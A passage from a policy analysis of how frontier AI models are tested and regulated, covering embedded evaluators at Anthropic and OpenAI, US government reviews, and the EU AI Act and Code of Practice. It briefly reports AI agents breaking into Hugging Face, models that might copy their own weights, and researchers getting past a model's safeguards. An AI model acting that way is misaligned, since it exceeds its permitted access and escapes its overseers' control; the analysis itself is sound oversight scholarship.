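Anthropic and OpenAI soon announced arrangements that go further. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* said that six staff of the testing group METR had access much like that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a report to be delayed.

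| Tester | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, by agreement | Major models before and after release, sometimes with reduced safeguards | Public reports reportedly paused in June 2026 |
| US agencies under the June order | Covered models, for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them | Framework unpublished; agencies share assessments with developers "as appropriate" |
| UK AI Security Institute | Whatever each developer agrees to | Some results |
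| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Reports that Anthropic cannot veto, with narrow redactions |
| Four groups at OpenAI | Within a scope agreed with each group | Independent reports, with redactions and possible delays |

Some redaction is reasonable, because a full report might reveal trade secrets or help an attacker. Delay could matter more than redaction, because a warning published a month after release is still useful to customers but comes too late to affect the decision to release.

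Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits their level of access but overstates their independence, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objected in September that safety claims still depended on tests run by the companies or by assessors they had chosen. The embedded assessors were also chosen by the companies. Still, a company that ended such an arrangement after a bad report would be expected to explain why.

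### Is testing compulsory in practice?

Some lawyers and journalists doubt that an American developer can refuse a government test. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the June order as "voluntary in form" and stresses the extensive process it sets up for the review. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, was still asking in late July whether the framework was truly voluntary.

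The best evidence for these doubts came ten days after Trump signed the order. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a limited version of its more powerful model Mythos 5, that week. According to PBS, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials on Friday 12 June that researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. The same day, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic said it could comply only by cutting off every user, and it took both models offline.

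Anthropic complained that the directive did not specify the national security concerns. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026)). A senior administration official blamed the company, saying its "recklessness" in dealing with the problem had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026)).

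When the restrictions ended after several weeks, Anthropic could offer Fable 5 widely again, but Mythos 5 only to American organisations that the government had approved (Newsday (2026)). A government list of permitted customers looks a lot like a licence. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) had argued in June that the administration was moving towards the licensing that its own order disclaimed. Other developers would conclude that being on bad terms with the Commerce Department could hurt their business.

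But Anthropic had been giving the government access to its models since 2024 and had not refused a test. The restrictions followed a complaint about a model already on the market. The case shows that the government can take a model away from its users at a few hours' notice, but not that companies suffer for refusing to take part in testing. If cooperation offers so little protection, the case may even weaken the incentive to cooperate.

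Other evidence also suggests that companies keep some freedom. They objected to a 90-day review and got a 30-day one. Critics quoted in Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) thought the order would change very little about how and when developers release models. The Congressional Research Service treats refusal as a realistic possibility and warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline. It says they might hesitate because government testers may ask probing questions about a model's design and training data, and a federal store of such details would be an attractive target for hackers.

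Calling this access "compulsory" seems too strong, although a large American developer would probably think hard before refusing it. The pressure to agree works best on companies that need the government's goodwill and hardly at all on a Chinese developer that publishes its model's weights. It can also secure access for testers without settling what they may examine or what should happen if they find something dangerous. Congress could settle those questions by law. The Congressional Research Service cites one bill, H.R. 6356, that would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, but the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

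## The EU AI Act: binding duties and the power to enforce them

EU law has settled some questions that Congress has left open. Martino Lena notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that Anthropic did not give Britain's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. The institute had no power to insist. The European Commission's AI Office can demand access to a model on the EU market, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses.

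These powers come from the EU AI Act, a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Most of the Act covers AI systems for particular uses, such as recruitment or medical devices, and national authorities do much of the enforcement. A separate chapter covers the general-purpose models that companies build those systems on. Only the Commission enforces that chapter, so a developer deals with one regulator instead of 27 national ones.

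### Which models and companies the Act covers

The Act places its duties on the "provider" of a model, usually the company that developed it. A model is legally general-purpose if it "displays significant generality". Nobody can measure generality precisely, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) provide a rule of thumb. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a model counts if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

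The stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, the Commission presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold of 10^26. The ten thousand chips that would need about four months to reach California's threshold would pass the EU's lower threshold in under three hours and the 10^25 threshold in under twelve days. The EU's stricter duties also have no revenue test, whereas SB 53 exempts small companies from its framework duty.

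A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model passes the threshold, or after learning that it will. A company planning a large training run may therefore have to report a model before it exists. When it notifies the Commission, the provider can argue under Article 52 that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The argument must be based on what the model can do, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The provider could show, for example, that its model performs far worse than the leading ones despite the compute it used. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the model keeps its classification if the Commission finds the evidence insufficient.

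The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the 10^25 threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. This power matters because better training methods let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute. The Commission says it may consider the model's test results, number of users and access to tools. A provider with new reasons can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law.

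According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules apply to a company, wherever it is based, once it makes a model available in the EU through an online interface, a download, a cloud service or another product. Before doing this, a provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. The representative keeps the model's technical documents for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

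The Act covers Chinese developers that publish their models' weights, though providers of open models need an EU representative only if the model poses systemic risk. Enforcement would be difficult against a company with no staff or assets in Europe, and nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

#### Models that are not yet on sale

It is less clear how far the Act applies before a model's release. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before companies place them on the market. But providers of models with systemic risk must address risks from a model's development as well as its use, and the duty to notify can begin before training ends. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The Act gives some support to that reading,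 but a provider could contest it.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exemption for models that serve purely internal processes and do not affect people's rights, but the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. A developer that uses its strongest model only internally may therefore still have to comply. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents with the two companies' agents.

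### What providers must do

Article 53 of the AI Act lists four duties for providers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to the AI Office on request. They must tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of open models without systemic risk are exempt from the first two duties.

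These duties are mainly about information. A provider has to document its tests, but Article 53 does not prescribe any. A company that ran a few weak tests and recorded them honestly could comply.

Article 55 goes further for models with systemic risk. It adds four duties, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives the wording.

| Duty | Operative words | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
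| Evaluation | "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" | Which tests to run, and which results should cause concern |
| Risk management | "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" | How far the provider must reduce each risk |
| Incident reporting | "without undue delay" | How many days the provider has |
| Cybersecurity | "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" | Which attackers the model must be safe from |

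The evaluation must include adversarial testing, or red teaming. The Act gives little other detail. Article 55 has four clauses on subjects that take up dozens of pages in developers' own frameworks.

Some of these terms are hard to apply to current practice. "Standardised protocols" barely exist for the most important tests, such as studies of novices. "Adequate" security presumably can't mean protection against the most capable state attackers, since RAND judged that impossible at present.

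The Act also has no capability threshold and, unlike the Seoul pledge, does not call for companies to set their own. Article 55 requires a provider to "mitigate" the risk but does not specify how much risk may remain when the model goes on sale. The provider does not need the Commission's approval to release it.

There is a good case for general wording, because tests go out of date quickly and amending an EU regulation takes years. Systemic risk includes serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights and "society as a whole", so the duty covers dangers that lawmakers did not foresee. But a company cannot be sure in advance what compliance requires, and if the Commission fined a provider for poor testing, it would have to persuade a court of what the state of the art required at the time.

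Other documents are supposed to supply the detail. A provider can rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists. If the European standards bodies refuse to write one or miss their deadline, the Commission can adopt its own "common specifications" under certain conditions. A provider that follows none of these must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

### The timetable and the 2026 amendments

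The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them through investigations and fines until 2 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers before the AI Office, described the office's approach during that year as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers of models launched since then must comply from launch. The extra time matters fairly little at the frontier, where developers replace their best models several times a year.

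In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028, but it gave frontier developers no extra time. The comparison in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no changes to the thresholds, to the general duties of providers, or to the duties to evaluate models and mitigate systemic risks.

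The omnibus gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on a model from the same corporate group, such as a developer's own chatbot. The Commission also supervises AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines.

### From a letter to a recall

The Commission's powers over providers become more severe from one article to the next.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
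|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and other information | It must need them to assess compliance, and must state its purpose and a deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, with access to it | The information it has is insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Request measures, including restriction, withdrawal or recall | The measures must be "necessary and appropriate" |
| 101 | Impose a fine | The provider broke a rule intentionally or negligently |

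Suppose the AI Office suspects that a model on sale in the EU gives novices too much help with a biological weapon. It could begin with a "structured dialogue", a formal discussion with the provider, and then request the provider's test results under Article 91. The provider must answer accurately, and a misleading reply can bring a fine even if the model turns out to be safe.

If the answers are not enough, the office can itself evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. Under Article 92, the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through an online interface or "further appropriate technical means", including source code. That wording seems broad enough to cover a version of the model without its safeguards. But the Act does not mention such versions, and a provider might object that handing one over is dangerous.

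If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern", Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to reduce the risk. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores the request. If the provider offers commitments during the dialogue, the Commission can make them binding by decision and close the case.

Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 (the rules on documentation and representatives), but the same clause oddly omits Article 55, whose duties include model evaluations and cybersecurity. If a provider neglected those duties, the Commission would probably have to evaluate the model first or go straight to a fine. The power to restrict or recall a model does not explicitly depend on an evaluation, though a court would still expect the Commission to show that so drastic a step was proportionate.

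The Commission must give reasons for requesting access and hear the provider before imposing a fine. This procedure is slower than the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June, but closer to the statutory process Anthropic said it wanted.

#### How large a fine could be

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million.

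The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the €15 million limit applies, which would be 30% of a year's revenue for a company with a turnover of €50 million. Both limits are maximums. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and take account of commitments the provider made under a code of practice. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

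A fine of €300 million is comparable to the cost of developing a leading model from scratch. A large developer could probably afford it, but losing access to the EU market might cost much more. If the provider in the example earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, a year without sales there would cost it €2 billion in revenue.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. The Commission confirmed the requests at a press briefing on 1 September, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), so some accounts date them to September.

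One strand of the requests covered safety and security, particularly for the most advanced models, and the other covered copyright and transparency. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, adds that most of the requests went to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the office. The first round was therefore partly a way to reach those companies, rather than a list of the most dangerous models.

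Each letter was titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler found the contents more complicated than the title suggested. The office expected providers to have already checked whether their models met the criteria, prepared their documents and, where necessary, appointed a representative. It also asked providers of models with systemic risk about Article 55. Later in the year the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents.

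The office has also opened other channels for information. Anyone can submit a complaint, companies that build on a model can report its provider, and people who work with a provider can report wrongdoing confidentially. These channels could matter more than the formal requests, since an employee may know which tests a company skipped.

By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. This testing is separate from the AI Office's power to evaluate models under Article 92.

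### Is the office moving fast enough?

Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from "a company blog post" that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that he called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. His complaint about the office was a little unfair, because the Commission could not yet enforce the rules. But providers had already been under a duty to report serious incidents for almost a year.

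On 11 September, a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the AI Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that providers should "get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. He also called the Act "fully enforced", which was premature because the Commission had full power to enforce the rules but had only just begun to ask questions.

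By late November the EU does not seem to have gone much further. The open letter from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged it to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market, according to Uuk. Three months is not long for a regulator to build a case that will survive in court, but AI models change quickly. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 about three months later, so the model that prompted an investigation can easily be superseded before the investigation ends.

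The letter also called for more capacity to check providers' claims, for example about compute and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. The omnibus similarly says in its introduction that the Commission should give the AI Office adequate staff and money, including enough permanent employees with technical expertise. That passage does not bind the Commission and is subject to the EU's normal budget process, but the new tasks in the same regulation are binding. The Commission has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, but one adviser does not make up for a shortage of testers.

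More staff would not solve every problem, because, as Martino Lena points out, providers still decide much of what counts as safe or as a conclusive test. In its report on GPT-6 Astra, for instance, OpenAI counted the model's refusals as successes when it measured dangerous abilities, assuming the model could have done the tasks it refused. OpenAI disclosed this cautious choice, but another company could count refusals as failures, which would make a model with the same abilities look safer.

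She proposes a public list of the points at which developers make such judgements, so that the AI Office can compare them. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies. These teams would see more, but they would cost more than a list. Both proposals address the same weakness in the present system, which is that a fine for misleading information deters a company only if the AI Office can find out that the information was misleading.

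## The EU Code of Practice: an optional way to meet a legal duty

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies much of the detail that Article 55 of the AI Act leaves open. A developer may refuse to sign the Code, but it still has to meet the duties in the Act.

Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission's AI Office organised the work. Verfassungsblog (2025), a blog on constitutional law, describes this as a co-regulatory procedure. Two of the three chapters, on transparency and copyright, concern the duties in Article 53. The third, on safety and security, concerns Article 55, so it matters only to the few companies whose models have systemic risk. It is 40 pages long (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025).

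Three working groups drafted that chapter. They covered risk assessment, technical mitigation and governance, according to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Act had set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, but the experts finished it on 10 July, after nine months' work. Developers then had just over three weeks before the duties took effect.

### Three ways to comply

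Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), a provider can follow a code of practice or a harmonised standard to show that it complies. If it follows neither, it must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission".

Suppose two developers release similar models and only one has signed the Code. Both must test their models and reduce the risks. The signatory can describe how it carried out each measure in the Code, which the Commission and the AI Board have already judged adequate. The other has to explain its own method and persuade the Commission that it is adequate.

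The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that a company in this position compare its measures with those in the Code, and warn that it may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. The Code is therefore a benchmark even for companies that reject it, but they cannot tell from this how far they may depart from it. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports that lawyers at William Fry thought the final text left key questions unanswered.

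Signing the Code has some practical advantages. Muller and Teilhard De Chardin's *GPAI Code of Practice* mentions potentially fewer audits, less friction with regulators and easier information requests. The Commission also takes a provider's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

But signing does not change the duties, the maximum fine or the Commission's powers. Samwald and colleagues accept at the start of the chapter that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". The Commission could still find a signatory in breach of the Act, for example if its tests missed an obvious danger. A signatory that skips one of the Code's measures has not automatically broken the law, because the fines are for breaches of the Act, but it would lose its best evidence and have to show that it met the duty in another way.

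### Why the Code gives no presumption of conformity

Only a harmonised standard can create a presumption of conformity, though many summaries claim that signing the Code creates one. Under *Article 40*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a general-purpose model that conforms to a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. The European Commission explains that public authorities then bear the burden of disproving conformity.

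The difference would matter in a dispute over whether a provider's biology tests were good enough. If the provider had followed a cited standard for such tests, the Commission would have to show that the tests did not meet the Act's requirements. Following the Code would give the provider useful evidence but would not place that burden on the Commission.

| Route | What the provider shows | Burden of proof | Available for frontier models in December 2026 |
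|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | It follows the Code's measures | Stays with the provider, who can use the Code as evidence | Yes |
| Harmonised standard | It conforms to a standard cited in the Official Journal | Moves to the Commission, for the duties the standard covers | No |
| Other adequate means | Its own measures meet the Act's requirements | Stays with the provider | Yes |

The confusion may come from Article 53(4), which deals with codes and standards in consecutive sentences. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) clarifies in its introduction that codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

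#### The abandoned power to give the Code general validity

The Commission could once have given the Code more formal status. The original Article 56, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allowed the Commission to approve a code through an implementing act (a binding measure that sets out how to apply an EU law) and give the code "general validity within the Union".

The Act did not define general validity, but this status would presumably have confirmed, in a legally binding form, that providers anywhere in the EU could rely on the Code. Signing would have remained optional, because Articles 53 and 55 would still have allowed providers to comply by other adequate means. General validity also would not have created a presumption of conformity.

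The Commission does not seem to have used its power to approve a code, and the omnibus abolished that power on 27 July 2026. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publishes its conclusion. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still refer to an "approved" code, but this probably won't cause much trouble, because the omnibus's introduction says that providers can rely on a code the Commission has found adequate.

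Under Article 56, the Commission can still adopt "common rules" for the duties in Articles 53 and 55 if it finds the Code inadequate. Unlike the Code, those rules would bind every provider. Developers that prefer an optional code therefore have some reason to keep it credible.

### How a harmonised standard comes about

The route to a presumption of conformity can be long, as it has been for EN 18286, a European standard on quality management for AI. The process begins when the Commission asks the European standards bodies for a text that covers particular legal requirements. Two of those bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee on AI in June 2021. Experts join it through their national standards bodies and write the drafts. Commission officials attend the meetings and point out problems but do not help with the drafting.

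CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). The Commission had asked for a new standard because the aims and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the quality management system the Act requires.

An adopted standard creates the presumption only once it is cited in the Official Journal. The Commission must first check the standard against the Act. If satisfied, it has the standard cited, with an annex that matches the clauses to the legal requirements. The Commission does not seem to have cited EN 18286 yet.

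EN 18286 supports the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, so even after citation it will not help a developer show that its frontier model is safe. The other standards the Commission has requested, on subjects including data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, support the same rules.

It makes sense to write standards for high-risk systems first, because EU product law has long used standards to spell out what a manufacturer must check before a sale, and the high-risk rules follow the same model. A recruitment system also has a definite purpose, whereas a general-purpose model can do thousands of things. Lawmakers provided codes of practice to cover general-purpose models until a standard exists.

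The standards for high-risk systems were late, which was one reason the EU postponed its rules for those systems. A standard for frontier models would probably be harder to write, because experts still disagree about how to test them. Developers are therefore likely to depend on the Code for years.

### What the Safety and Security chapter asks for

The chapter's ten commitments cover the first plans for managing a model's risks, its testing and release, and the reporting of anything that goes wrong.

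#### The framework

Under Commitment 1, each company writes a framework much like the ones that followed the Seoul summit, but it has to meet deadlines and send the framework to a regulator. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the criteria for systemic risk, and at least two weeks before release. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

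The company must review the framework at least once a year, and sooner if something suggests it is inadequate, such as a serious incident. The company can change its promises, as Anthropic did in February 2026, but it must log how and why. The framework must also remain "state-of-the-art", so the AI Office could object to a change that left the framework behind current research.

#### Risk tiers and the decision to proceed

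Commitments 2 to 4 cover finding risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable. Every signatory must consider four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

It must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. This list leaves companies less choice than they have in their voluntary frameworks. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025. Both companies signed the Code, so they have to cover both subjects for the AI Office.

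The company then estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, using either numbers or a rating such as "moderate". Ziosi, one of the vice-chairs who led the drafting, and her colleagues later found that company frameworks rarely linked a model's abilities to the likelihood of harm. The Code only partly fixes this weakness, because a company now has to make that link but can do so rather vaguely.

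For each of the four risks, the company must also define risk tiers, which work like the capability thresholds in existing frameworks. The Code requires the tiers to be measurable and to describe what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. Reaching a tier triggers safeguards that the company has described in advance, but does not by itself prevent a release.

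The company must leave a safety margin when it applies the tiers. Suppose it sets a tier at 70% on a test of biological skills, and its model scores 65%. If better tools and instructions have usually added ten points to such scores after release, the company should treat the model as if it had reached the tier. The margin must also allow for the chance that tests underestimated the model or that people could get around its safeguards.

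A signatory may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take whatever steps are necessary, such as withholding or recalling the model. It must also add safeguards and assess the risks again. Unlike Anthropic's current policy, this rule has no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful. A company could try to write such an exception into its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it would have to justify this to the AI Office.

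#### Safeguards and security

Under Commitment 5, a model's safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. The company chooses the methods, which might include filtering the training data, monitoring users' requests or giving vetted users access first.

Commitment 6, on protecting the model from theft and unauthorised access, is more specific. The company must say which attackers its security is meant to stop, including well-equipped criminals and insiders. The chapter's glossary describes the outside attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company. Insiders include senior managers, spies who have got jobs at the company, and models that try to copy their own weights. Anthropic had dropped sophisticated insiders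 from its ASL-3 standard two months before the experts published the Code.

An appendix lists the expected protections, such as keeping a register of every place where the company stores the weights, encrypting the weights, running background checks on staff with access, and isolating the model from other systems. The company may replace a listed protection with another that achieves the same purpose.

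The Code does not expressly require companies to protect against the most capable state attackers. But a company must also plan for any other attackers it expects, given what its models can do, and the AI Office could reasonably ask a company with a very capable model why it does not expect foreign intelligence services to target it.

A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A thief would gain little from stealing the less capable model. The exemption covers more models each time a better open model appears.

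#### Model Reports

Before release, the company writes a Model Report under Commitment 7 to explain why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. The report must state the conditions under which this reasoning would fail, describe how the company made its decision, and give the results of all relevant tests.

The report must also explain how the company scored the tests and include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These details could help with the problem Martino Lena identified, because the AI Office could see how each developer counted refusals and compare the results fairly.

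The company does not have to wait for the office's approval before releasing a model. The Model Report is due only by the time the model goes on sale, so the office may have no time to read it first. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version with its main reasons for proceeding without delay. The company normally has to update the report at least every six months for its most capable models. If it deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the safety argument, it must update the report before releasing the new version.

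#### Outside testing

Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model, unless it is at least as safe as a model that has already met certain conditions. They need suitable expertise, enough information and, where appropriate, access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Samwald and colleagues suggest that 20 business days is long enough for most tests.

Testers count as "independent" if they do not depend on the developer financially or in their management and operations, and if the developer cannot control their conclusions. A group that earned most of its income from one developer might not qualify. If the developer searches early and still finds no suitable testers, it can release the model without outside tests, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could become important because few groups have both the skills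 and the independence.

Outside testing continues after release. The company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its reasoning where available, and a version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not take legal action against evaluators for publishing what they find if they follow certain rules. It cannot normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. These duties do not apply if the model is about as safe as the earlier one, or safer.

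#### Serious incidents

Commitment 9 turns the Act's phrase "without undue delay" into deadlines, which start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of model weights | 5 days |
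| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The same deadlines apply if the company only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm. It must send an update at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days of doing so. The Code allows a late first report only in exceptional circumstances.

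If the Act covers the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, the reporting deadline would be five days. The Code's reporting commitment applies to a model's whole life, including its development.

Much of what companies send the AI Office will not be public. Under Commitment 10, a signatory publishes summaries of its framework and Model Reports only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information from them. Outsiders may therefore struggle to tell whether a company follows the Code, even if the AI Office can.

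### Who has signed

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller companies that probably have no model with systemic risk, so the Safety and Security chapter requires little of them.

xAI, now SpaceXAI, signed only that chapter. In July 2025 it said that it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Code harmful to innovation and the copyright rules an overreach. It has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

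Meta signed none of the chapters. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The second complaint has some basis, because the Act does not mention risk tiers, five-day deadlines or random samples of test results. But Article 55 is so general that any practical guidance would have to add to it. Declining the Code also creates uncertainty for Meta, which must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

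No Chinese developer was on the list. Of the sixteen companies that first signed the Seoul commitments, eight had signed the whole Code, xAI had signed one chapter, and seven, including Meta, Samsung, Naver and Zhipu, had signed none of it. Some of the absent companies may not sell a covered model in the EU, so absence does not always mean that a company objects to the Code.

### Working out what the text means

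The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories that is meant to make companies apply the Code consistently. At the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the office discussed how information about models in real use could improve risk assessments, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Such information can reveal dangers that pre-release tests missed.

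The Code also requires companies to forecast future risks, which is one of its more unusual duties. For each risk with tiers, a company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It might forecast a 70% chance of passing the next biology tier between March and September 2027. Companies can use ranges or probabilities and draw on forecasts they have made together, but they must explain their assumptions. Once a model is on sale, they must also make their best efforts to collect information for these forecasts.

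A good forecast would give the AI Office time to prepare before a more dangerous model arrived. But forecasts could also be misleading, and companies have an incentive to predict that such models are far off. Comparing forecasts from several developers would help, because the office could ask why one company expected to reach a similar level years after its competitors.

Commitment 8, on who is responsible for risk inside a company, has also needed interpretation. It divides the work into four roles:

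- overseeing the whole process
- managing the risks day to day
- supporting and monitoring that work
- checking independently that it is adequate

A company can satisfy this part of the Code by giving the first role to a board committee, the second to executives who run research or products, the third to an executive who runs neither, such as a chief risk officer, and the fourth to someone such as a head of internal audit. The separation matters because a research director who wants to release a model may not be the best judge of its dangers.

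The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, examines what these provisions require. It concentrates on the division of roles because it finds that this most needs clarification. It interprets the provisions using their ordinary meaning, their purpose and related laws, compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives companies a detailed checklist. The study does not bind courts, but a company that ignored the checklist might have to explain why to the AI Office.

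### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

The Code is detailed, but it lets each company decide where to set its risk tiers and how much risk to accept. METR (2025) wrote an example framework based on the requirements of the Code and California's SB 53, but did not believe it would reduce risks to acceptable levels. A company could therefore complete every part of its framework and still release a model that is too dangerous.

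Defenders of the Code can point out that it still limits companies' freedom, since every signatory must cover the same four risks and meet the same deadlines. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models, and thought that, as a minimum standard, it might also indicate the norms that will shape expectations worldwide. The drafters also had little to copy, and *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) describes their work as the world's first major effort of its kind. A fixed limit set in July 2025 might also have been badly out of date a year later.

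The company's judgement is also not final. The company must explain to the AI Office why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and if the Office finds the explanation weak, the Commission can use its powers under the Act. Article 55 requires the company to mitigate systemic risks even if it considers them acceptable.

This is a good answer in theory, but it depends on the AI Office being willing to overrule a developer, which it does not seem to have done publicly yet. To overrule one, the Office would have to decide for itself how much risk is too much and defend that decision in court, and neither the Act nor the Code contains a figure it could rely on.

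The office can at least compare companies, since most of the leading American developers have to send it their frameworks. But the comparison would be less useful if they all loosened their thresholds together. The Code defines "best practice" as what providers of these models accept as best, so the benchmark could fall if the companies lowered their standards. Its definition of "state of the art" goes beyond best practice to include the latest research, which would give the office grounds to object.

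## State laws in the US: publish a safety framework and keep to it

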